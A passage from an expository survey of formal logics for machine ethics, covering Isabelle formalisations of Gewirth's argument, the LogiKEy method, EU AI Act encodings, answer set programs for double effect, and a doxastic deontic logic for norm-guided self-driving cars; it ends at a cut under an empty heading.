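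None of the systems meets R3, although Kant's formula gives a good reason to require it. Suppose Karli has lost her memory and makes a false promise to raise money for a traveller called Karli, not knowing that she is that traveller. She believes she is acting for a stranger, so the law to test is that everyone who wants some person to have travel money makes a false promise. FULL instead replaces both uses of her name with the same variable, so it tests the law for people who want money for themselves. Korsgaard thinks that Kant's formula works best against the temptation to make an exception of oneself, and a logic that does not distinguish "for Karli" from "for me" cannot always be used to detect that temptation.

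## Gewirth's argument for rights

Kant's test starts from a maxim and a law that the agent must be able to will for everyone. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that ethics could start from less, namely the fact that somebody is acting for a purpose. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts must accept what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency, on pain of self-contradiction. Under this principle, you should respect the rights to freedom and well-being of the people your acts affect, as well as your own. The main steps are in the first person:

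1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. My purpose is good, by my own standards.
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them, which means that others must not interfere with them.
6. So every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving", so a burglar's purpose is good for the burglar. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, step 5 is still a prudential claim, which protects the agent's own interests. It becomes a moral claim in step 6. The agent's only ground for claiming the right is that she is an agent, so she has to grant it to every other agent. Strictly, the argument shows only that every rational agent must accept that all agents have these rights, not that agents do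 have them.

A logic for this argument must handle the word "I", because the person steps 1 to 5 are about depends on who asserts them. It also needs higher-order quantifiers, because step 3 covers all purposes and the principle behind step 4 covers any property that a purpose requires, while first-order quantifiers range only over individuals. Finally, it must express goodness, necessity and obligation together, since steps 4 and 5 combine them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller provided all of this in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), and added a stronger version of the result in 2019.

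### Sentences as functions

No theorem prover existed for this combination of features, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller defined it inside higher-order logic, which extends first-order logic with quantifiers over functions and properties. In this method, called shallow semantical embedding, every sentence becomes a function that takes a context and a possible world and returns true or false. When robot A is the speaker in the context, "I am carrying the medicine" returns true for the worlds where A is carrying it. The result for "Unit 7 is carrying the medicine" depends only on the world.

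The operators are functions too, which turn sentences into new sentences. Their definitions copy the semantics of DDL, including its functions av and ob:

| Sentence | True in context c at world w if |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | φ is false in c at w |
| □ₐφ ("φ is settled") | φ is true in c at every world in av(w) |
| O(φ/σ) ("given σ, φ ought to be") | ob counts φ as obligatory among the worlds where σ is true, reading both in c |
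| ∀x φ | φ is true in c at w for every value of x |

The variable x can stand for an individual, a purpose or a property. Apart from DDL's conditions on av, pv and ob, everything in the logic is a definition, so existing provers for higher-order logic can work with it immediately. An embedding encodes the semantics, from which the inference rules follow, whereas DCEC keeps the rules without the semantics. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) gives a simpler example of this, in which a few definitions produce all of the modal logic K and one condition on the accessibility relation turns it into KD.

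The designer still has to prove that the embedding has the same theorems as the original logic. One way is to add a deep embedding, which represents formulas as data, and compare it with the first embedding. According to *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026), Isabelle can now check most of this comparison automatically, so far for propositional and first-order modal logic.

### True whenever anyone asserts it

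The contexts come from the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", "here" and "now". In Kaplan's logic, a context consists of a speaker, a place, a time and a world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller keep only the speaker and the world.

The sentence "I am speaking" is true whenever anyone says it, but it is not a necessary truth, because the speaker could have kept quiet. Such a sentence is indexically valid in Kaplan's sense, meaning that in every context it is true at that context's own world. Ordinary validity also requires it to be true at all the other worlds. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, produced an example of the difference with one context and two worlds, where a sentence is true at the context's own world and false at the other.

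Gewirth's claims seem to have this status. Nobody has to be an agent, but he thinks no agent can consistently deny needing freedom. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore state nearly all the premises as indexically valid. They also add to Kaplan's logic an operator □ᴰ, read "it is a priori that", where □ᴰφ is true exactly when φ is indexically valid.

### The proof and its unstated premises

Several premises come more or less directly from Gewirth. An agent's purposes are good for it, and so is anything it needs to achieve a good purpose. Every purpose requires freedom and well-being, which an agent might have or lack. A person has a claim right to something if, ideally, nobody ought to interfere with her having it.

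These premises were not enough. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added one that makes being an agent essential to whoever is one, so that an agent in one context is an agent in all of them. They also report three implicit premises that Gewirth's argument had left out:

- Goodness: ◇ₚφ → O(φ/□ᴰ Good(a, φ)). If φ is possible, then given that φ is a priori good for a, φ ought to be.
- Ought implies ought to can: Oᵢφ → Oᵢ◇ₐφ. If φ is ideally obligatory, it is also ideally obligatory that φ be open.
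- Interference: somebody interferes with φ if and only if φ is not open.

Here "possible" means true in some potential version of the world, and "open" means true in some version that is still available. Kant's "ought implies can" is already a theorem of DDL, and the second premise strengthens it. This premise is close to Gewirth's text, in which someone with a duty to do something also ought to be free to do it.

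These premises imply that a person's freedom and well-being are a priori good for her, so she ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for her to have them, so others ought not to interfere with them, which means she has a claim right to them. Isabelle checks the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second, and automated provers can find each of its sub-proofs. Nitpick found a model of all the premises with one context, one individual and two worlds, which shows that the premises are consistent.

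### What else the premises prove

*Theory GewirthArgument*, the commented proof file, derives steps 1 and 2 and then never uses them. The goodness of freedom and well-being comes instead from the added goodness premise, which is much stronger than it looks. In DDL nothing is obligatory on an impossible condition. "It is a priori good for Ann" is true at every world or at none, so if it is not true, it is an impossible condition. But the premise asserts a conditional obligation for everything that is possible. The following argument therefore works:

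1. Ann could lack freedom and well-being. (Premise)
2. Given that lacking them is a priori good for Ann, she ought to lack them. (1, goodness premise)
3. Lacking them is a priori good for Ann. (2, since the condition must be possible)
4. Ann ought to lack them. (2 and 3)

The same steps prove that anything that could be either true or false ought to be true. The formal theory therefore proves both Gewirth's conclusion and its moral opposite, that somebody ought to interfere with Ann's freedom. Nitpick could still find a model because this version of DDL does not combine obligations that cannot be fulfilled together. The proof never uses the assumption that Ann acts, so she has the right whether or not she is an agent.

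The goodness premise should instead be an ordinary conditional: if something that could be true or false is a priori good for someone, it ought to be true. The argument then needs steps 1 and 2. Ann is an agent in every context, so in every context she has a purpose that is good for her and requires freedom and well-being. Freedom and well-being are therefore a priori good for her, and the rest of the proof works as before. The four-step argument above fails because nothing now makes it good for Ann to lack freedom.

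Even the repaired premise contains the step that Gewirth's critics are most likely to dispute. It goes from what is good for Ann to what ought to be, without specifying whose "ought" this is. Gewirth's step 5 was supposed to be prudential, but the formalisation has only one kind of ideal obligation, so Ann's right already binds everybody. Step 6 then only replaces Ann with a variable. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller are right that this generalisation is purely logical, but only because an earlier premise already contains the disputed step.

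Kornai suggested in 2014 that an advanced AI system bound by Gewirth's principle would always respect basic human rights, assuming it could recognise itself and human beings as agents. But if the system used the premises as published, it could also prove that it ought to violate those rights.

### Is somebody behind every misfortune?

Half of the interference premise is that whatever somebody interferes with is no longer open, which is reasonable if we count only successful interference. The other half implies that someone is preventing whatever is not open, so a machine that reasoned from it would attribute every misfortune to someone's interference. If a drought leaves Ann no way to stay healthy, it follows that somebody is interfering with her health. It also follows that somebody is interfering with two and two making five, since that is not open either. Nitpick's model has only one individual,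 so when she cannot have freedom and well-being, she is the one interfering with them.

The published proof assumes that Ann's freedom and well-being are open if and only if nobody interferes with them. But the reasonable half of this assumption, that nobody interferes with them if they are open, is enough if we add that somebody could interfere. Avoiding interference is then a weaker consequence of keeping Ann's freedom open, and DDL makes the weaker consequences of a duty obligatory as long as someone could violate them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also tried requiring only that the premise be indexically valid, but their tools could then neither prove nor refute the argument.

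### Choosing the logic by experiment

Benzmüller and colleagues use the Gewirth proof as a case study for LogiKEy, their method for designing ethical and legal reasoners. LogiKEy has three layers, with logics at the bottom, ethical or legal theories above them, and applications on top. The designer embeds a logic, checks it with provers and model finders, writes a theory in it, and explores what the theory implies. If the results are wrong, the designer may change anything, including the logic. Benzmüller and colleagues don't look for a single standard deontic logic because they expect the search for the most suitable one to remain open for a long time. On this approach, the requirements for a logic emerge from work on a particular theory instead of being fixed in advance, as they are in the 2019 list.

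In their other case study, Benzmüller and colleagues tested two logics on data protection rules. European law requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase data that they have processed unlawfully. Suppose a separate agreement obliges a company to keep a customer's data if the processing is lawful, and the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In KD, Isabelle derived a contradiction within milliseconds, and from that an obligation to kill someone called Mary. The researchers then switched to Åqvist's system E, in which O(φ/σ) is true if φ holds at all the best worlds where σ holds. Nitpick found a model of the rules in this system, and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

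The published queries in system E do not include the obvious practical question of whether the company should erase Peter's data. The unconditional obligation operator gives the wrong answer. In the best worlds overall, the processing is lawful and the company keeps the data, so the operator implies that the company ought to keep it. To get the right answer, a program has to query what is obligatory given that the processing was unlawful.

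Such experiments reveal a fault only if somebody runs the right one. LogiKEy tells designers to explore a theory's implications, and asking whether Ann has a right to lack freedom would have exposed the problem with the goodness premise. A list of requirements is a useful source of such tests, even for a designer willing to change logics.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) also makes the logic adjustable, in a system that checks the reasoning of language models. The options include KD and a dyadic logic.

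### The EU AI Act

Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, listed what a logic would need to represent a legal text. Besides obligations, permissions and prohibitions, they found contrary-to-duty obligations, duties that fall on particular agents, beliefs, time, exceptions and vague terms. Several of these often occur in one sentence. For example, if a provider of a high-risk AI system has reason to consider that the system breaks the rules, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Another rule gives an authority a duty when it has reason to think that a body it has approved no longer meets the requirements, so the breach and the resulting duty belong to different agents.

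Their experiments covered obligations, permissions, prohibitions, broken duties and agency, but not belief or time. In one encoding, the provider of a high-risk system ought to inform the authorities if the system does not comply. Isabelle derived this duty correctly. But the duty depends on whether the system actually complies, not on the provider's evidence, so a provider would have it even with no sign of a fault and would not have it if the evidence of a fault were misleading. The encoding also uses an ordinary conditional for the rule instead of DDL's conditional obligation. The duties to comply and to report non-compliance therefore hold in the same way, and if it is possible to do both, DDL combines them into an odd single duty to comply and report non-compliance.

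Lawniczak and Benzmüller extended DDL in two ways to assign duties to agents. The first gives each type of agent, such as providers or importers, its own versions of av, pv and ob. It handled broken duties without trouble, and Nitpick found models with up to two worlds, but it can attach a duty only to a whole type of agent, not to, say, providers of a certain kind. The second uses one set of functions that take the agent as an input, which allows such distinctions. Broken duties caused difficulty in this version, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world. With only one world, nothing can be both possible and avoidable, so there are no actual or ideal obligations.

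This failure seems to come from the search and not from the logic, because giving every agent a copy of the same two-world model of DDL yields a two-world model of the second version. A third logic, a version of STIT logic with time and obligations, posed a different difficulty. In it, every moment has a later one and time never loops back, so all its models are presumably infinite, and Nitpick looks only for finite ones.

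### Requirements met and missed

The Gewirth formalisation goes beyond R4 because it quantifies over purposes and properties as well as individuals. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller consider this necessary, but first-order quantifiers might be enough if purposes were a sort of object, as fluents are in DCEC. The proof applies its premise about properties only to freedom and well-being.

The formalisation meets only one of the requirements set out for the reasoner in 2019, the one for explanations. The Isabelle proof follows Gewirth's steps closely enough for a philosopher to read, and when a claim does not follow, Nitpick can often show why. The formalisation does not compute the effects of actions or look for the best action.

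The logic only partly meets R1. It combines obligation with several kinds of necessity and possibility, but it has no operator for intention. It treats "acts on purpose" as a relation between an agent and a sentence's meaning, and no premise connects this relation with what the agent intends or does. Two sentences have the same meaning in this logic if they are true in the same contexts and worlds, so an agent who acts for one purpose also counts as acting for every logically equivalent one.

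The lack of a belief operator is more serious, since Gewirth's conclusion is about what agents must accept. In the proof file, "Y accepts that X has a right" means that "X has a right" is true in Y's context, at Y's own world. The logic therefore cannot represent an agent with false beliefs, or one agent's view of what another believes. For the same reason, it only half meets R3, because Kaplan's contexts give it a real "I" but it cannot place that "I" inside a belief.

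R2 is missing altogether. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say it would be straightforward to restore Kaplan's times to the contexts, which would give the logic a "now". But a machine still could not represent what somebody believed yesterday about a duty due tomorrow. That would require a belief operator with its own time.

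## Ethical theories in logic programs

Most of the formalisations so far depend on modal operators. Some researchers leave the operators out and use logic programming, because they think an ethical theory mainly needs an account of what acts cause and rules that allow exceptions, and logic programming provides both. Dyoub and colleagues point out that people treat ethical rules as defaults, and that logic programs are easy to read. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, add that several theories can share one description of the world, which makes their verdicts comparable.

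Logic programs also have a practical advantage, because the search for a program's consequences always ends if the program mentions finitely many things. The search can therefore establish that there is no proof that an act is forbidden, which a prover for full first-order logic cannot always do.

### A small program

Answer set programming is the form of logic programming that Berreby and colleagues use. A program is a list of rules, such as these:

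```
ought(R) :- promised(R), not excused(R).
excused(R) :- damaged(R).
promised(unit7).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and R stands for any robot. "not excused(R)" is true when the program gives no way to derive excused(R). A minus sign expresses a stronger negation, which is true only when the program gives a way to derive it. An answer set is a set of facts that the rules jointly support. A program can have several answer sets or none, but this program has exactly one, which contains promised(unit7) and ought(unit7). If we add the fact damaged(unit7), the obligation disappears. A rule with nothing before the ":-" is a constraint, which discards any answer set where everything after the symbol is true.

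The word "ought" in this program is an ordinary predicate with no logic of its own, so the program would work the same way if we replaced the word with "blue".

### One dilemma, two verdicts

Berreby and colleagues divide moral reasoning among four models:

- The action model computes what happens at each time. It is a version of the event calculus with "automatic events", which occur whenever their preconditions hold, as when a trolley rolls on by itself.
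- The causal model traces chains of consequences. An event causes the fluents it starts, and a fluent causes the events it is a precondition for.
- The model of the good marks events as good or bad by the rights or values they affect, and gives them weights.
- The model of the right contains the ethical theories. Each one has rules for when an act is impermissible, and permits every other act.

Their example is a doctor choosing among three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. Of 100 patients given the treatment Gamma, 50 are cured and 30 die, and 30 of the cures depend on organs from the patients who die.

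| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Act utilitarianism | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | Permissible | Impermissible |

The doctor values helpfulness, so each cure counts as 1 and each death as −1. The totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. The rule for act utilitarianism makes an act impermissible if some other act has a higher total, so only Gamma is permissible. Under double effect, only Beta is permissible, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma has a bad effect that leads to a good one.

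Replacing one model can change the verdicts. If the doctor cares about the right to life instead of helpfulness, an event that involves people without violating this right counts as good, so an unchanged patient is worth as much as a cured one. The totals become 60, 50 and 40. Act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha, while double effect permits both Alpha and Beta.

The printed rules also show that when a program permits whatever it cannot prove impermissible, a typing error can turn a prohibition into a permission without warning. The rule for double effect uses the name "benefitsCosts" for the test of costs and benefits, but the rule that defines the test uses "benCosts". The program can derive nothing about a name that no rule defines, so as printed it would permit Alpha. The published results list Alpha as impermissible, so the program that produced them presumably used the same name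 in both rules.

Their Kantian rule is too strict. It forbids any act that causes an event involving people, unless that event is the act's aim. It would forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged.

The 2017 rules also count only what an act causes, not what it prevents, so the five people saved by diverting a trolley would not count. An earlier version, *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), did cover prevention. In its trolley example, the agent could switch the trolley or push someone in front of it, and the program's only answer set had the agent switching. But that version compares good and bad events in pairs, so an act that killed three people in one place and three in another would pass the test of proportionality if it saved four somewhere else.

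### Deciding whether harm is a means

The doctrine of double effect forbids using harm as a means. In 2015 Berreby and colleagues criticised early programs by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya because one rule labelled the killing in the pushing case as intentional instead of deriving this. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya replace the label with a test, under which a harm is a means to a goal if the goal would not have come about without the harm.

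They apply the test to terror bombing. Under the program's rules, bombing a civilian target kills civilians, which terrorises the enemy, and the terror ends the war.

1. Abduction: from the observation that civilians died and the war ended, the program infers that the terror bombing took place.
2. Intervention: it makes "civilians are killed" false, whatever the other rules imply, and leaves everything else alone.
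3. Prediction: it checks whether the war still ends.

The war does not end, so the deaths were a means and the bombing is impermissible. In the program for tactical bombing, destroying a military target ends the war directly, so the war still ends after the intervention and the deaths count as a side effect.

Berreby and colleagues reject this kind of test as a definition of causation. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, but her throw still caused it to shatter. Their program instead follows the chain of effects and preconditions that actually occurred. It also equates using something as a means with intending it, so one rule covers both conditions of the doctrine.

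Each approach goes wrong where the other succeeds:

| Case | Is the harm a means? | Counterfactual test | Causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug causes nausea, then cures the patient | No | No | No |
| Beta is given to cure people, and the organs of a patient it kills happen to save a stranger | No | No | Yes |
| Terror bombing ends a war that a blockade would otherwise have ended | Yes | No | Yes |

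Both consider the nausea itself instead of deleting the patient, so they get the first case right, which DCEC's means operator does not. In the second case, the causal rule forbids the treatment because of an extra benefit that the doctor never relied on. The counterfactual test makes a worse mistake in the third case, where it excuses the killing because there was a harmless alternative.

The contrast between the two groups is not absolute. Even in 2015, Berreby and colleagues needed to know what would have happened to say that an act prevented something, and they worked this out by following causal links that were never activated. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) added explicit counterfactual tests. Once the program has found a causal chain from a choice to an outcome, it simulates the same scenario with that choice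 reversed. It can also search all the alternatives to see whether the outcome could have been avoided. For the third case, the two methods together would show that the bombing ended the war and that the war would have ended without it.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also model the case that led Kamm to propose the doctrine of triple effect. A trolley can be diverted onto a side track that loops back towards the five, but the body of a man on the loop will stop it. In a study they cite, 56% of people thought diverting it was permissible. The counterfactual test classes hitting the man as a means, so double effect forbids the diversion. The test for triple effect also checks whether the man would have escaped being hit if he had not been pushed. Nobody pushed him, so this counterfactual does not hold and the program permits the diversion. If the agent has to push him onto the loop first, the counterfactual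 holds and the program forbids the act.

These are the verdicts Kamm wanted, but the test checks only whether the agent put the man there. It would also permit someone to divert the trolley out of hatred for the man. Kamm distinguishes acting because the man will be hit from acting in order that he be hit, and the program does not represent this distinction.

### The extensionality objection

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise both projects but object that the systems in both are extensional, with no intensional contexts. They argue that such systems quickly produce inconsistencies when representing knowledge, belief and intention. They also think the quantifiers in logic programming are too limited to model the doctrine of double effect.

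Their evidence for the first charge is the contradiction about the owner of the knife. We can write its three premises as an answer set program:

```
knows(a, killer(owner(knife))).
-knows(a, killer(moe)).
same(moe, owner(knife)).
```

No contradiction follows. Answer set programming treats different names as standing for different things, and "same" is just another predicate, so the program does not replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe". It has one answer set, which contains exactly these three facts. The contradiction returns only if the programmer adds a rule that allows one name to replace the other inside "knows".

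Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make a similar assumption themselves. Their main definition of a means assumes that every object has at most one name or expression referring to it, which rules out the premise that Moe is the owner of the knife. They give a second definition for cases where this assumption fails. The charge of inconsistency also hardly applies to these two projects, since neither includes knowledge or belief in its rules. The doctor's belief that helpfulness is good appears in the program only as the fact that helpfulness is a value.

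The charge about quantifiers is partly right. A variable in a rule works as "for all", and Berreby's programs can add up the weights of all an act's effects and compare every available act with every other. The 2019 list included quantifiers mainly for comparing acts. But the programs lack a good way to reason about individuals they cannot name. If a radar shows only that somebody is in a building, the programmer has to invent a name for the person or list the candidates. Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples use hardly any variables and need a new program for each scenario.

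### What the programs lose

Treating different names as different things prevents the contradiction, but it can make the program count one person twice. Suppose one camera reports that Moe is on the side track and another reports that the owner of the knife is there. The program counts two people, predicts two deaths if the trolley goes that way, and may choose the wrong track. The programmer can add rules under which whatever is true of one is true of the other, as long as no such rule applies inside "knows". But the programmer must then decide for each predicate whether swapping the names is safe, which is the distinction that DCEC builds into its operators.

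False beliefs about identity need more rules. For example, an agent who wrongly thinks that Larry owns the knife should conclude that Larry is the killer, but the program derives this conclusion only if the programmer adds a rule for it.

Nested attitudes raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Nothing prevents us from writing

```
believes(rescuer, believes(bystander, ought(rescuer, help))).
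```

But everything inside the outer brackets is only a complicated name. If the bystander also believes that anyone who ought to help will do so, the program does not conclude anything about what the bystander expects. The programmer would have to supply rules for reasoning inside beliefs, and inside beliefs about beliefs. With enough of these rules, the program encodes the proof system of a modal logic. Some natural rules would also keep many solvers from finishing, because those solvers start by listing every case. For example, if anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it, a single belief produces infinitely many facts.

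Other agents' mistaken beliefs are hard to represent for a related reason. An answer set describes one world, and these programs use it as both the truth and everyone's view of it. Berreby's framework already labels each fact with the simulation it belongs to, so one could perhaps add a simulation for the world as the bystander sees it. What the rescuer thinks the bystander sees would then need a third simulation, and each further level of belief would need another.

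### Adding obligations

Several researchers have put obligations into answer set programming, though not beliefs about them. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* turns "p is obligatory" into a constraint that discards any answer set without p. To allow for violations, it exempts cases where some condition holds. For Chisholm's man, who ought to help his neighbours, the exempting condition is that he does not go:

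```
-go :- not go, not -go.
```

This rule discards only those answer sets that leave it open whether he goes. The paper reports two admissible worlds, one where he goes and tells the neighbours and one where he does neither. That avoids the contradiction, but nothing in the program favours the first world. The method also gives an equivalent constraint for the opposite norm, that he must not go, if the exempting condition is that he goes. The constraint therefore does not distinguish a duty to go from a duty not to go. The paper also excludes nested operators, so its programs cannot express a belief about an obligation.

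An older proposal, *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023), does better here. It uses constraints that an answer set may break, but each violation adds a penalty, and the solver looks for the answer sets with the lowest total. An answer set that leaves out the man's obligation to go incurs a penalty, so the best answer sets have him going. If it is a fact that he stays at home, the penalty is unavoidable and the duty not to tell the neighbours takes effect. However, the rules do not allow an act to be both obligatory and left undone in the same answer set, so when he stays at home the obligation disappears and only the penalty shows that he did anything wrong.

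Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on a version of Pac-Man with added ethical rules, using their program to filter out moves that broke the rules. They report performance comparable to earlier work and ethically preferable results.

### Requirements met and missed

Berreby's framework meets the three requirements for the reasoner better than DCEC's double-effect program does. It has arithmetic and causation built in, it can pick the best act, and its causal traces help explain a verdict. Act utilitarianism seems to need no modal operator when an outside checker with complete information applies it.

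These ethical programs do less well on the requirements for the logic. They do not meet R1, because they have no operators for attitudes. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that they handle intention only implicitly, and their program could not single out the self-driving car that likes killing dogs. R2 requires times on attitudes, but the programs put times on events and facts. They do not meet R3 either. The program refers to the doctor by name and cannot represent a doctor who does not realise that the name is her own. R4 is met for finite lists of named things.

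## Conflicting norms and mistaken beliefs

Logic programs can be guaranteed to finish their searches, but those used to model ethics have no operators for belief. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a logic that includes belief ("doxastic" means "concerning belief") and keeps much of the computational advantage, but gives up most of what a deontic logic can normally express. The logic is meant for agents such as self-driving cars, which have to act even when their norms conflict and they are unsure of the facts.

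### Why a logic should tolerate conflict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry discusses a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought he ought to leave home to fight the Germans and also ought to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation. As with Chisholm's man, these two obligations produce a contradiction in KD and make everything obligatory in K.

It seems reasonable to require that a logic for machine ethics tolerate conflicting norms, even if Kant, Mill and the philosopher W. D. Ross were right to assume that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for real dilemmas. A machine takes its norms from several sources, such as traffic law, its manufacturer and its owner, and nothing guarantees that these agree. A programmer can also create a conflict by accident. A machine that reports the conflict is better than one that concludes from it that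 everything is obligatory.

An obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it do not contradict each other by themselves. The contradiction needs further principles, and the encyclopedia describes two pairs that are sufficient:

- Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, and whatever an obligatory act brings about is also obligatory.
- "Ought" implies "can", and someone who has two duties has a duty to do both things together.

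A logic that allows dilemmas must give up at least one principle from each pair. In his Minimal Deontic Logic, the logician Brian Chellas gave up the first principle of the first pair and the second principle of the second pair. His logic adds to propositional logic the axiom that nothing impossible is obligatory and the rule that if B follows logically from A, then OB follows from OA.

In *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023), each world has a collection of moral standards, and each standard is a non-empty set of worlds. Something ought to be the case if it is true in every world of at least one standard. For Sartre's student, one standard might contain only worlds where he leaves and another only worlds where he stays, so he ought to leave and ought not to leave. But no standard contains a world where he does both, so he has no obligation to do the impossible.

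### Ross's paradox and the atomic fragment

Chellas's rule still allows a puzzle that Alf Ross published in 1941. If you ought to mail a letter, it follows that you ought to mail it or burn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who burns the letter could then claim to have done at least one thing right. Kjos-Hanssen's argument about the neighbours' barn also used an obligation of this kind as a step, namely to go or burn the barn.

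Engesser and Ciabattoni block the inference by restricting the grammar. In their fragment of Chellas's logic, O and F apply only to atoms (single facts or acts) or to other simple norms. "You ought to mail the letter or burn it" is not a sentence of the language, so nobody can derive it. The restriction was partly inspired by Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy that held that each command has a single goal.

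Without compound contents, Chellas's axiom and rule have almost nothing to apply to. The only valid implication left between simple norms is that each implies itself. A program can therefore treat "mailing is obligatory" and "mailing is forbidden" as unrelated propositional letters, and both can be true. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that this gives the same inferences as Chellas's logic for these sentences. So the fragment contains hardly any logic of obligation, much like the logic programs in which "ought" was an ordinary predicate.

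The restriction excludes some real duties, such as a provider's duty under the EU AI Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. A programmer can get around this when setting up a decision for the machine by adding an atom "remedy", requiring it to be true exactly when the provider does at least one of these four things, and making "remedy" obligatory.

### Conditional norms and norms about norms

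The next step adds conditional norms, written O(x | φ) for "x is obligatory given φ" and F(x | φ) for "x is forbidden given φ". The content x must still be atomic, but the condition φ can be any combination of sentences. Two axioms govern these norms:

- From O(x | φ) and φ, infer Ox.
- From F(x | φ) and φ, infer Fx.

The designer specifies conditional norms explicitly, while Ox means that an obligation is in force. A conditional norm is not a material conditional, so a false condition does not by itself make it true.

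The axioms allow detachment from facts but not from other obligations. Suppose I ought to visit Tom, and if I visit him I ought to give him a letter. The obligation to give him the letter follows only once it is a fact that I visit him. The Stanford encyclopedia uses a similar example to show what conflict-tolerant logics tend to lose. The loss matters less here, because the program that chooses the best act will still recommend visiting Tom and giving him the letter, which breaks neither norm.

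Norms can also be about other norms. Engesser and Ciabattoni's example is O(F smoking | F drinking), or "where drinking is forbidden, smoking ought to be forbidden". This does not imply that smoking is forbidden there, because whoever makes the rules may fail in their duty to forbid it.

To reason in this logic, a program treats every norm as a propositional letter, adds one ordinary conditional for each conditional norm in the input, and runs a solver for propositional logic. Deciding whether a set of sentences can be true together is NP-complete, as it is in propositional logic. The solver's search always ends, unlike a search in DCEC or FULL.

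### Norms that depend on beliefs

The belief operator Bₐ means "agent a believes that". An agent's beliefs must be consistent, and the agent is always right about what it believes and does not believe, but it can be wrong about everything else. A second operator, B̂ₐ, means "a considers it possible that". An agent considers a statement possible when it does not believe the statement's negation.

Engesser and Ciabattoni consider a self-driving car that may have to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, although there might be a cyclist on its right. Let r be "the car moves right" and c "there is a cyclist". The norm F(r | Bₐc) forbids moving right if the car believes there is a cyclist, while F(r | B̂ₐc) forbids it if the car cannot rule one out. If the car cannot tell whether a cyclist is there because its camera is dirty, only the second norm applies.

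Norms of this kind are closer than the Isabelle encoding was to the AI Act's rule for providers who have reason to consider that their system breaks the law. The match is not exact, because a provider can have good reason to believe something without believing it.

Beliefs can also be about norms. If F(r | B̂ₐc) is in force and the car cannot rule out a cyclist, moving right is forbidden, but the car may not believe this because it may be unaware of the norm. If it does believe the norm is in force, it will also believe that moving right is forbidden. A car programmed for another country might believe in a rule that does not exist where it is driving. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's agents, by contrast, always know their subjective duties.

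### Choosing the least bad act

When an agent cannot comply with every norm, it has to choose which to break. Putting a price on violations is not a new idea. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), an agent can suspend a norm temporarily at a cost proportional to the norm's weight. Engesser and Ciabattoni define a decision problem with these parts:

- the facts that the agent's choice does not affect, including its beliefs about them
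- the acts it can choose, and a constraint on which combinations are possible
- a list of norms, each with a positive whole number as its weight

The norm O(x | φ) is violated if it exists, φ is true and x is false. F(x | φ) is violated if it exists and both φ and x are true. The best decision minimizes the total weight of the norms it violates. One can calculate this total objectively, from the actual facts, or subjectively, from the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs leave something open, the subjective total is the highest total in any situation compatible with them.

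In the car example, the norm "move right if an emergency vehicle approaches" has weight 1 and "do not move right if there is a cyclist" has weight 2. The car knows both norms and knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching. The last row is a variation on the published example.

| Is there a cyclist? | What the car believes | Objective cost of moving / staying | Subjective cost of moving / staying | Best act objectively | Best act subjectively |
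|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unsure | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | Stay | Stay |
| No | Unsure | 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 | Move | Stay |
| Yes | No cyclist | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Stay | Move |

In the second row, the car blocks the emergency vehicle although the road beside it is clear. In the third, it endangers a cyclist because of a mistaken belief. The distinction resembles the one between objective and subjective oughts in STIT logic, but dominance would not determine what the unsure car ought to do, since moving is better in one case and worse in the other.

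Engesser and Ciabattoni chose the worst case because they consider the best case unrealistic and see no reason to treat all possible situations as equally likely. The rule handles the ten trapped miners well, because blocking neither shaft leads to one death at worst and blocking either one could lead to ten. But the rule ignores probability. If the chance of a cyclist is p, moving right has an expected penalty of 2p, which is lower than the penalty of 1 for staying whenever p is below one half. Under the rule, a car that could never completely rule out a cyclist would never make way for an ambulance. The logic doesn't set how unlikely something must be before the car believes it is false, so the designer would have to decide.

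### When the two verdicts coincide

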